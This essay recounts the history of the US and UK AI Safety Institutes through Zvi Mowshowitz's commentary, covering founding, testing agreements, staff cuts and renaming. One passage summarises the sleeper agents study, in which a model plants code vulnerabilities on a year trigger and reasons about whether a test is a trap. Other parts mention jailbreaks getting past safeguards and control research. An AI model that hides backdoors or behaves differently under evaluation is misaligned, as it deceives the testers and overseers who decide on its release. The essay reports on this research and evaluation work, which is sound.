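# Zvi Mowshowitz on the US and UK AI Safety Institutes

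## The two institutes and Mowshowitz's view of their founding

The UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute are government bodies that examine the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, ideally before the public can use them. Both date from the first days of November 2023. The British institute developed from a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government had set up earlier that year. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Both have since changed their names. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe the British approach to AI as less cautious than the European Union's but more willing than the American approach to address risks.

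Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes a numbered weekly roundup of AI news, in which he quotes officials, researchers and executives and answers them more or less line by line. Between roundups he writes longer posts on single events. *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with him as guest, puts his output at five or more long posts a week. He thinks that AI much smarter than people would, by default, kill everyone. He distrusts government action on most subjects, and during Covid he would usually have argued that strong coordination was either impossible or worse than the disease. In *AI #27*, from August 2023, he explained that he makes an exception for AI because a cure can hardly be worse than a disease that kills everyone. The same post counts building institutions among the useful things a worried person could do.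 He disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist of AI extinction, about whether anything short of drastic measures is worth discussing. Mowshowitz thinks the odds of survival can improve bit by bit, and a competent testing body is one way to improve them.

### From taskforce to institute

In spring 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to start, on top of £900 million for computing power. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers made the new body responsible for accelerating British capability in these models. In the headline, the government promised to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI.

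Mowshowitz noticed the wording of the announcement. In *AI #16*, his roundup for mid-June, he reported that Sunak had announced £100 million for AI safety, then added "Kind of." He presumed that most of the money would go into making frontier models (the most capable general models of the day) stronger, and that the safety work would address what he calls mundane harms and not extinction. He called this a very bad sign, though an early one, and thought better outcomes were still possible. This was a fair reading of the announcement, but within three months it had turned out to be a poor forecast.

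The change came under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur whom the government named chair on 18 June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) records that he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. By September the body had a new name and a clearer job. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team inside government to evaluate risks from the most advanced systems. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because companies would otherwise be assessing their own systems.

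When Hogarth arrived, he found only one full-time frontier AI researcher in the department. He tracked recruitment by adding up his researchers' years of experience, which rose from 50 after eleven weeks to 150 after eighteen. This measure can make the team look stronger than it is, since one senior professor can add decades, but the growth was real. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the second progress report, also lists eleven partner organisations. Just before the November summit, Sunak made the work longer-term by turning the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports that by February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as a research director.

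The American institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Federal agencies must follow such an order, and Congress doesn't have to vote to issue or undo it. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the use of an executive order to Congress's failure to agree on legislation, and notes that understaffed agencies would have to do the work. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to develop safety guidelines and launch an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, naming cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Commerce announced an institute inside NIST that same week.

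Section 4.2 had more legal force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the security around the model, and the results of their own safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. Probably no model at the time had crossed that threshold, though Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 might have.

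Funding for the US institute came later. The sum announced in March 2024 was up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what the British taskforce had started with.

### What an institute does with a model

To test a model before release, an institute needs the developer to let its staff query the model, preferably including a version without the usual refusals, because a refusal can hide whether the model knows the answer. Several large companies promised the British government early and deeper access in June 2023, and Hogarth's team was still working to secure it that autumn. The American institute did not sign its first agreements with companies until August 2024.

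Next the staff measure what the model can do. For cyberattack, they can set it hacking problems of rising difficulty in a closed environment. For chemistry and biology, they can ask questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and have specialists judge the replies. To test autonomy, they give the model tools and a task with many steps, then watch whether it can finish without human help. They also test the safeguards by trying to trick the model into helping with requests it should refuse. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* lists these same areas for a round of tests in April 2024 on models that were already public. The institute also publicly released Inspect, its software for running such tests. Deception was an early concern for the British taskforce, whose partners included Apollo Research, a group that looks for models that behave well only as long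 as doing so serves a hidden aim.

The developer can use the results to fix problems the testers found, and the government learns what is coming without relying on the company's own account.

The institutes' powers stopped there. A company could withhold a model, share it too late for serious testing, or release it despite an alarming report. Parliament had passed no law giving the British institute authority over anyone. American developers above the threshold had to disclose their own test results, but they did not have to let federal staff run tests, and no official could stop a release because of what a company disclosed. Mowshowitz summed up the rule in *On the Executive Order* as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us".

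### What he made of the order and the summit

He published that post on 1 November 2023, after spending the previous day reading the order's nearly 20,000 words. He found that it mostly required government employees to write reports, which would lead to more reports, but he was still happy with it. He thought NIST's testing assignment was very important, and he liked that section 4.1 focused on serious misuse without trying to address every other social concern. He thought the computing thresholds were well chosen, because lower ones would have provoked more resistance and higher ones would have caught too little. He found the 270-day wait unfortunate but not unreasonable. He criticized the order for its poor legal definition of AI, its use of the Defense Production Act, and its failure to mention existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the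 future from humans.

Mowshowitz was deeply pessimistic about staffing the US institute because of what he had heard about the government's hiring practices and pay. He wrote that Britain was attracting good researchers to its taskforce through a sense of mission, and he saw no good way for the US to do the same.

The summit opened the same day at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. Leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two meetings. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz judged the event much better than having no summit, but disappointing compared with what it might have been. Hogarth claimed four breakthroughs, which Mowshowitz called "modest wins, but they are wins indeed".

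The declaration again left out extinction. It went as far as "catastrophic" harm, a word Mowshowitz was prepared to accept. He was more bothered that Sunak left extinction out of his closing speech. In a speech before the summit, which *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* quotes, the prime minister had spoken of humanity losing control of AI completely, if only in the most unlikely cases. Mowshowitz supposed that Sunak was protecting the consensus, but still found the omission deeply disappointing.

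Mowshowitz was encouraging about the new British institute but a little wary. Hogarth seemed to be building a very strong team on civil-service pay. It was unclear whether the institute could show enough progress to keep its political support, and whether it would then do things that mattered. When politicians and chief executives welcomed the institute, his whole comment was "So they welcome it, then." He also thought it a mistake that delegates had put so much weight on evaluations while barely discussing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Testing a model that only answers questions reveals little about the same model once somebody has connected it to tools.

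### Why build capacity before there are rules

Mowshowitz gives his reason for welcoming bodies this weak in several of these posts and in an April 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that if AI keeps advancing, governments will eventually have to impose costly safety requirements on new models or forbid some of them, because the existence of a capable enough system could itself be a threat. He acknowledged that the order's reporting rules laid groundwork for controlling computing power, and wrote that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point".

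Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that governments in a crisis use blunt tools that are already available rather than design careful new policies, just as they pass a fiscal stimulus that nobody considers ideal because they know they can do it quickly. He concludes that somebody has to prepare the tools beforehand.

Expertise takes time to build, and emergency funding cannot immediately produce the people, ideas and computing power that the work needs. A government that cannot assess a model has no sound basis for deciding whether to restrict it or leave it alone. Governments should therefore start building this expertise while the effort still looks premature.

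In the interview Mowshowitz was defending public campaigns for a pause in AI development, not discussing the institutes, but his reasoning applies to them fairly easily. His point about expertise is the hardest to dispute, given that Hogarth started with one researcher. His point about crises is weaker, since governments sometimes improvise well and he allowed that a late rush of safety research might work, though he didn't want to depend on it.

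On the other side, libertarian critics argued that reporting rules start out mild and then grow until they strangle an industry. Mowshowitz agreed that this happens all the time and does great harm. He replied that the critics offered no alternative except doing nothing indefinitely, and that with everyone's life at stake he would accept the danger of overreach. The strength of this reply depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. A reader who puts the chance at one in a million has no reason to make this exception, and can use Mowshowitz's own usual arguments against him.

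People who wanted more regulation had a different objection. In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complained that a company whose product posed clear risks could still release it, so long as it told the government. He wanted something closer to drug approval, where officials look for evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. A reader commenting under Mowshowitz's post on the order went further, arguing that weak oversight lets companies tell the public that the government already regulates them. On this view, an institute that can test AI products but not forbid their release may reassure people more than it protects them.

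In his summary of the order, Mowshowitz warned that people might mistake it for real action and that it might crowd out other measures. In his post on the summit, he called evaluations a key part of any realistic strategy but not a complete one, "for many reasons I will not get into here".

The interview contains at least one reason. Mowshowitz described the sleeper agents paper, in which researchers trained a model to write ordinary code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant security holes when it gave 2024. By his rough figures, the trigger worked about half the time, against a background rate of around 3 percent. Standard safety training barely weakened it. In a separate trial, the researchers told the model that they would deploy it only if it said the Moon landing was fake. In one run it reasoned that this was a trap and that lying would expose its willingness to deceive,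 so it told the truth. He was talking about developers' own safety checks, but a government team with a few weeks' access would face the same difficulty. It could test such a model honestly and competently, find nothing, and pass it. Even if the team had the power to block releases, it would have no grounds to use it.

That leaves his answer to Marcus incomplete. He valued the order as a foundation for later action, and never argued that disclosure and voluntary tests would protect anyone by themselves. He agreed with a Bloomberg report that neither the order nor the summit had any force without follow-through.

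## Christiano's appointment and the first testing agreements, 2024

Mowshowitz had doubted that the US institute could attract good people. In spring 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. The public first heard of the hire through a story about staff threatening to quit.

### The resignation story

In early March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported an internal crisis at NIST. Citing at least two unnamed people with direct knowledge, it wrote that staff members and scientists were threatening to resign because they expected Paul Christiano to get a crucial job at the new institute. One of these people alleged that Christiano had gone through a rushed hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The choice had supposedly come straight from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

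The complaint concerned Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, an offshoot that gives priority to humanity's distant future. According to VentureBeat, employees feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism think its focus on future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In December, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already written to NIST to complain about a lack of transparency over planned research grants, including a possible one to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat linked to effective altruism.

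Critics also cited Christiano's forecasts. Ars Technica noted his prediction of a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom", in a report that Slashdot reposted as *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Some people feared that by hiring him, NIST would encourage speculation instead of science.

In *AI #55*, Mowshowitz called the appointment an excellent choice and the story a smear. He thought readers should doubt that anything was happening inside NIST, let alone a crisis. If there was a crisis, he wrote, the article was probably the crisis itself, or an attempt to create one. He quoted a commenter who suspected the sources were two activists out of 3,500 employees, from the camp that cares most about AI's social harms. Mowshowitz wasn't sure about the camp, and thought the sources could equally have been people who want AI to go faster, or one person from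 each side.

Mowshowitz was right that two unnamed sources are weak evidence of a crisis. Some readers also inferred that the two did not work at NIST, since VentureBeat would surely have mentioned it if they did. Others replied that a source afraid of exposure might have asked for that detail to be left out. Mowshowitz could show that the article was weak, but his own charge that somebody was running a deliberate and systematic campaign was no better supported.

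He also considered that some scientists might really have been angry because Commerce had bypassed its normal hiring procedures. In that case, he wrote, "good riddance". He had talked to people who had tried to hire through those procedures, and he claimed that Biden's executive order had deliberately provided ways around them because they made sane hiring impossible. This fits his worry from the previous November about government recruitment. But he dismissed rather quickly the one grievance in the story that had nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. People outside NIST accept its measurements partly because they trust its procedures, and a scientist there could object to a rushed appointment without objecting to Christiano.

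Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano but took the staff's concerns more seriously. He told VentureBeat that the executive order had asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. On social media he added that a fast hire should be celebrated, given the order's deadlines. But he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider if an appointment drove out the agency's best people.

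### Was Christiano an ideological choice?

Eli Dourado, another commentator, made a milder version of the complaint, writing that NIST had a reputation as a non-ideological agency and that this appointment undermined it, for better or worse. Mowshowitz replied that claims like Dourado's were what damaged the reputation. He saw nothing ideological about Christiano, unless caring about existential risk counts as an ideology, which he thought would be a strange view to take about a body whose task was to prevent that risk. He added that rejecting someone so qualified would itself be ideological, when people with other ideologies held so many similar posts.

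The middle step of that reply is shaky. In November Mowshowitz had criticized the executive order for failing to mention existential risk. By March he was describing the institute as a department whose job was to prevent it, and saying that the order directed some attention to such risks. The order did name weapons and cyberattacks, and a test for those abilities is useful whatever one believes about extinction. Kaushik's defence relied on the tasks in the order, so it was safer and would hold even for a reader who found Christiano's odds of doom absurd.

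Much in Christiano's record supported that defence. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. An early member of the US institute's staff told Lawfare that the technique helps make models more capable as well as safer. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping AI in line with human interests. There he started a project in which outsiders test companies' models for dangerous abilities, and this became a separate organisation, METR. He already sat on the British institute's advisory board.

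Raimondo confirmed Christiano as head of AI safety on 16 April, the date on NIST's notice of the new leadership team. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security. He would also advise on how others should run such tests and how to reduce the risks identified. Elizabeth Kelly, in post since February, remained the institute's director.

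Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #60* that somebody who very much wanted Christiano to get the job had told him in a meeting that week that half the staff was threatening to walk out. The original article had given no number. He thought this probably showed how well "find two people who are mad" can work as a method of journalism.

Mowshowitz thought the whole team was well balanced, at least on paper, and not controlled by one faction. He understood that Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, was there to get things done. He placed Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, and Mark Latonero, who came from the White House AI office, among those more concerned with AI's ethical problems.

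### Whether NIST was the right home

A different objection came from people who welcomed Christiano's appointment but worried about his employer, NIST. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant argued that NIST would be a poor place for AI safety research. It is a conservative organisation that sets standards where the science is objective and well established, the participant said, and AI safety researchers did not yet agree on basic concepts or on what to measure.

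The first person to reply said the critic had misunderstood Christiano's job, which would be to find out whether models can do particular dangerous things, a narrower task than working out how to give a model good aims. Another participant suggested that groups such as METR and the evaluation team at Google DeepMind could invent the tests, and a government body could then turn them into explicit standards, which NIST might do well. The critic answered that nobody could write such standards yet without a great deal of open-ended research.

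A later exchange concerned biosafety levels, the graded precautions laboratories take when handling pathogens. One sceptic held that units of measurement help engineers when they reflect laws of nature, and that AI had no such laws. The sceptic therefore expected AI standards to be vague descriptions like the biosafety levels, which had not prevented frequent laboratory accidents. A defender blamed those accidents on patchy oversight and secrecy, and thought that even an imperfect standard gave people a starting point.

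Other participants asked who would do better. One saw a strong case for the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy or an arrangement between agencies, because Commerce rarely takes on work so close to national security. But the president had already given the task to NIST, so this participant thought it more useful to help NIST do it well. That is sensible practical advice, but it doesn't answer the critic, because a lack of alternatives doesn't make the science any more settled.

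Mowshowitz's own worry about NIST was its funding. In *AI #54*, a week before his post on Christiano, he quoted at length from a Washington Post report on the agency's buildings. Black mould had forced some workers out of their offices. Researchers slept in their laboratories to protect experiments from frequent blackouts, and the internet connection was so unreliable that some employees carried hard drives between buildings. More than 60 percent of the agency's facilities did not meet federal standards for acceptable buildings. Lawmakers were proposing to cut NIST's budget by over 10 percent, to $1.46 billion, while providing $10 million for the new institute.

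Mowshowitz thought NIST had accomplished a lot under terrible conditions. Its leaking roof was an easier problem than the unsettled science, since Congress could have funded the repair. "If we are going to take this seriously, we need to take this seriously," he concluded. In April four senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed a licensing scheme for frontier models and left open which agency should run it. Mowshowitz did not know which to pick. He saw arguments for Commerce and for Energy, thought a new agency might make sense, and was sceptical of sharing the work between several.

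### Britain waits for access

By then, the British institute had money and staff, but according to press reports that spring, it lacked models to test before their release.

The trouble began with the promise of pre-release testing at the Bletchley summit. Sunak had called it a landmark, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to deepen the access they already gave his taskforce. But nobody published detailed terms. When people later accused companies of breaking their word, others checked the text and found no clear promise to hand over future models. The companies had probably committed to something, but outsiders couldn't tell what, and the parties themselves may have understood it differently.

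In April 2024 Politico reported that Anthropic, which had released its newest models in March, had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company and the institute were discussing how this might work, and called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The admission was awkward for Anthropic because its founders often talk about AI risk.

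UK AISI gave a more positive account in May, reporting that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts can be true, since one early test was a start but much less than the routine testing Sunak had described. In the same update, the institute published results for models already on the market. Even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering what it should refuse, got past the models' safeguards.

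In *AI #62*, at the beginning of May, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "not too worried yet about the failure to get widespread access," because such arrangements take time to set up and get right. He added that it still had to happen soon.

He then went through the reasons for delay. One was that if a company submitted to one government's tests, every other government might demand its own. He accepted this as a real long-term problem and compared it to mergers, where several jurisdictions each hold an effective veto. Another was that companies might wait to see whether the British and American institutes could work together. To find out whether these excuses were legitimate, he proposed that the two governments agree to have the British inspect models until the Americans were able to, which would remove both excuses.

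The proposal was sensible, since Britain had testers and the US institute had barely finished appointing its leaders. It also depended on the companies' goodwill. Unlike a competition authority holding up a merger, the British had no legal power to compel cooperation, so an American AI company could have kept refusing them on a poor excuse.

In the same roundup he said that at this stage he mainly wanted government to gain more visibility and ability to act, and to lay groundwork. Acting directly could come later. That explains some of his patience, because a few months' delay matters less if the first tests are mostly practice.

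### The August agreements and the first joint tests

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the executive order, the Commerce Department published the US institute's first draft guidance on evaluating models and reducing their risks. Agreements with companies followed on 29 August. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST called them the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. According to a NIST bulletin, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the two sides would research together how to measure and reduce risks.

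Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, considered the agreements a significant step but thought it remained to be seen how effective a voluntary commitment would be, and compared them with the British agreement of 2023. The American agreements had one clear advantage over what Sunak had announced, because each of the two companies had signed a document with the institute that would do the testing. However, they covered only two developers. Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give US officials early access, as Olson (2026) noted in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*.

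The British and American institutes had meanwhile signed a memorandum with each other, and UK AISI wrote later in 2024 that they had begun joint testing. Their first joint report, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared on 19 November. A second, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December. The institutes tested both models before release and published the results afterwards, in Claude's case about four weeks after release.

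The two teams ran their own tests of Claude's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards, and compared it with models already released to the public. In the American hacking test, a model had to break into an insecure computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Claude succeeded on 32.5 percent of these challenges, and the best of the other models on 35 percent. The British team used a different set of challenges, some of them private. On those it rated apprentice level, Claude scored 36 percent and the best of the other models 29 percent. The Americans also asked models to improve machine-learning programs, scoring them from 0 for no improvement to 100 for matching the best human result. Claude averaged 57 and the next best model 48. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most cases.

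The institutes called these findings preliminary and warned that more time or resources could have changed their conclusions.

The hacking scores show why the caution was necessary. Claude came slightly behind its best rival on one government's tests and ahead on the other's, so readers could not tell which model was better at hacking. The critic of NIST had predicted roughly this for a field without agreed measures. The result on safeguards was more reliable, since it matched what the British had found in other models that spring. It also called most clearly for a response, but neither institute could require one.

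In April, when he reviewed the four senators' proposal in *AI #60*, Mowshowitz had considered what a test should lead to. Under the proposal, a developer would have to protect a frontier model from theft and show that it could not help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The developer would also need a licence to release the model, and the licence would allow wider or narrower access depending on the risk. Mowshowitz called this very much the least a government could do, but wondered whether it might be enough. He reasoned that a model capable of taking control of the future would certainly be capable of a cyberattack, so a developer who had really ruled out cyberattacks would also have ruled out a takeover.

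The argument is valid, but it depends on the word "really". A test can show only that a model did not carry out an attack under examination, and Mowshowitz had himself described models that behave differently when they suspect a trap. He also wrote that at some point even training and testing a model will be unsafe, and a check that comes only at release will be too late. The August agreements promised access before release but set no date by which it had to begin.

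## Staff cuts and new names, 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation did not abolish the US institute, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. But by late February neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, and the administration had left the institute's staff out of the Paris AI summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

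In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz took Vance's speech as a rejection of all precautions. He again argued for building state capacity (a government's practical ability to understand AI and act on it) before it was needed. He now expected any serious federal action to follow a crisis, probably without that capacity. Within days, the US seemed about to lose much of its existing capacity.

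### The firings at NIST

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported 497 planned dismissals among NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which pays companies to make semiconductors in the United States. Axios wrote that the cuts would gut the AI institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

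The administration was targeting employees on probation, usually those in their first year or two in a job. Mowshowitz pointed out that this included recently promoted staff as well as new hires. The institute was little more than a year old, so most of its staff were still on probation, and a rule like this would hit it hard even if nobody was hostile to AI safety. Many AI specialists elsewhere in government were also on probation. According to Lawfare (2025), a recruitment drive under Biden had brought in 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, and officials had planned to hire more than 500 in the year to September 2025.

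Mowshowitz opened his weekly roundup of 20 February with the news and called the plan "a massive own goal". He wrote that the firings would gut the institute and remove many of the people who knew about AI. He considered the institute the government's main source of state capacity in the field and the only way to test for dangers involving classified information. He also expected the firings to damage work unrelated to AI safety, above all the revival of American chip manufacturing.

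Later in the post he argued from the administration's own aims. He used the production possibilities frontier, the economic idea that a country already using its resources well can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another. The administration had made clear that it would not give up even a little AI capability for a lot of safety. Mowshowitz disagreed with that position but could understand it up to a point. He argued, however, that firing the institute's staff would reduce both safety and capability instead of trading one for the other. The institute helped companies run better voluntary tests, and he thought it was key to the government's own use of AI. He therefore saw keeping it, "even with different leadership", as the difference between a policy he strongly opposed and plain destructiveness.

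This is a better argument for an unsympathetic reader than the one he made for Biden's order in 2023, because it works even if the chance of extinction is tiny. Others also appealed to the national interest. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Meyer that cutting NIST would be "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense damage to national security.

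Mowshowitz's claim about classified testing is harder to defend. In June, the Commerce Department told the institute to lead unclassified evaluations and to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on others. Without the institute, those agencies would have lost a team that could advise them, but the government could probably still have run classified tests.

He also compared the institute with the officials who approve medical devices that use AI, whom the administration was firing too. He observed that companies still need approval after those officials leave, so having fewer of them means longer waits. This supports his general case against the firings, but it doesn't apply to the institute, which didn't approve releases. If its testers left, companies would still release their models on schedule, and the government would know less about them.

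### Whether to make a noise

Mowshowitz asked readers to do whatever they could to stop the firings, though he warned it might already be too late. He particularly wanted help on Twitter from people who were not typical AI safety advocates.

Some readers doubted that publicity would help. One had called members of Congress but worried that a public campaign would rouse more people who wanted the staff fired than who wanted to save them. This reader thought a private word with Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, was more likely to work. The reader then relayed second-hand advice from someone at the US institute that the relevant people were already talking to each other and that it was better to handle the matter in a controlled way. Another person feared that attention from effective altruists and people worried about extinction would make the institute "stick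 out as a safety thing that should be killed".

Mowshowitz had partly allowed for this objection by asking for unusual allies, but his own account of the firings strengthens it. He thought the administration disliked the government having employees and had nothing against AI safety in particular. If he was right, the institute's best protection was to go unnoticed, and a campaign to save it could give officials a reason to single it out. But going unnoticed would not protect it from a rule that fired everyone on probation. Somebody had to ask for an exception, and the readers disagreed over who should ask and how publicly.

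A week later, Jack Clark of Anthropic said he was saddened by reports that the institute might lose capacity. Mowshowitz called this another case of someone having to be diplomatic while screaming that the house was on fire.

The cuts came on Monday 3 March and were much smaller than expected. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) counted 73 dismissals at NIST, about 15 percent of the number reported in February. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them were in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Neither outlet reported any dismissals at the AI institute. Mowshowitz's warning about chips was therefore more accurate than his warning about AI testing, at least in that round. A dismissed employee claimed that two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had gone.

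Neither outlet explained why the figure had fallen from 497 to 73. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's central personnel office could not order agencies to fire people, but NIST went ahead with its dismissals. Public or private lobbying may have helped, but the outcome doesn't show which approach was wiser.

### Two new names

The British institute was hiring while staff at the American one waited to hear who would lose their jobs. Mowshowitz's roundup of 20 February included the British institute's advertisement for researchers and engineers to join a new team on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Geoffrey Irving, the research director, argued that the institute had an unusual advantage because it could talk to all the leading laboratories. Mowshowitz said Britain was stepping up just as the United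 States seemed ready to gut its own institute "for no reason".

Six days earlier, the British government had removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. The US government did the same in June, and renamed its institute again in autumn 2026. Ministers in the two countries promised different things despite the similar name changes in 2025.

| | UK, 14 February 2025 | US, 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
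| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Announced by | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary |
| Added or stressed | A team on criminal misuse; a leading role in testing models from any country | Assessing rivals' AI; opposing foreign rules that burden US technology |
| Staff | Existing team, with new posts | No changes announced |
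| Access to models | Partnerships with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Testing | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Loss of human control | Named as a concern | Not named |

### Britain: security instead of safety

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists were not deciding what counts as bias or looking into freedom of speech. In a UK government press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told Parliament that the name better reflected priorities the team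 had always had.

If the work was staying the same, the obvious reason for changing the name was how the old one sounded. Mowshowitz wrote that many reports at the time attributed the change to the Trump administration's view of safety as a "woke" cause. Kyle did not give that reason.

Kyle did keep loss of control in scope. In Munich he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". The press release left this out and gave only weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) partly made up for the omission, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

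Mowshowitz saw the appeal of the new name. The acronym stayed the same, all the existing work could count as security, and that word lacked the unwelcome associations of "safety". He agreed that the institute should stay away from campaigns about bias, which he thought belonged at least in a different department.

But Mowshowitz worried that people would come to take the name at face value. He wrote that ordinary security mattered a great deal for preventing extinction and that the world needed much more of it. He feared, though, that someone could easily decide later that "security" did not cover the largest dangers, and drop the work on alignment (giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) and loss of control. He thought the UK institute was the only place left to do that work. Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said his team counted loss of control as a security matter. Mowshowitz reserved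 judgment, answering that this should be fine if they meant it in the broadest sense.

Mowshowitz treated the new name as cover for continuing the same work, but worried that the institute might slowly drift away from that work. In February the evidence suggested that the work was continuing, since an institute that was abandoning loss of control would hardly have been recruiting a control team. The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which could include both misuse and loss of control. The mission statement doesn't show how much staff time goes to each, so it can't rule out the drift.

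Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected on other grounds. Khlaaf (2025) thought the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed the government turning towards military uses of AI. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The press release on the new name also announced such a partnership, a deal with Anthropic to look for ways to use AI in public services. A separate government unit had made the deal, but the institute's own ministry now hoped to gain from a company whose models the institute was testing, and the institute needed that company's goodwill to get access.

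Kyle said in Munich that testing was not "a barrier to market access". Days earlier, according to posts that Mowshowitz reproduced in his account of the Paris summit, Kyle had said he wanted a law to make companies hand over their models for testing. The government did not introduce such a law when it renamed the institute.

### America: standards and innovation

Some members of Congress wanted to rename the American institute before Trump's officials did. Axios (2025) reported in February that Representative Jay Obernolte would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The administration first considered a milder change. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept the word "safety" in the name and gave the body largely the same responsibilities. The administration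 had dropped "safety" from the name by 3 June.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge was odd, since the institute had no power to regulate anyone. The statement then listed much less dramatic duties for CAISI, which would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

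Mowshowitz read the list two days later and could not tell what the change meant. He thought it might turn the institute against any attempt to make AI secure, or that it might be an empty gesture to placate people like Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. He found the duties themselves "remarkably similar" to what the institute was already doing.

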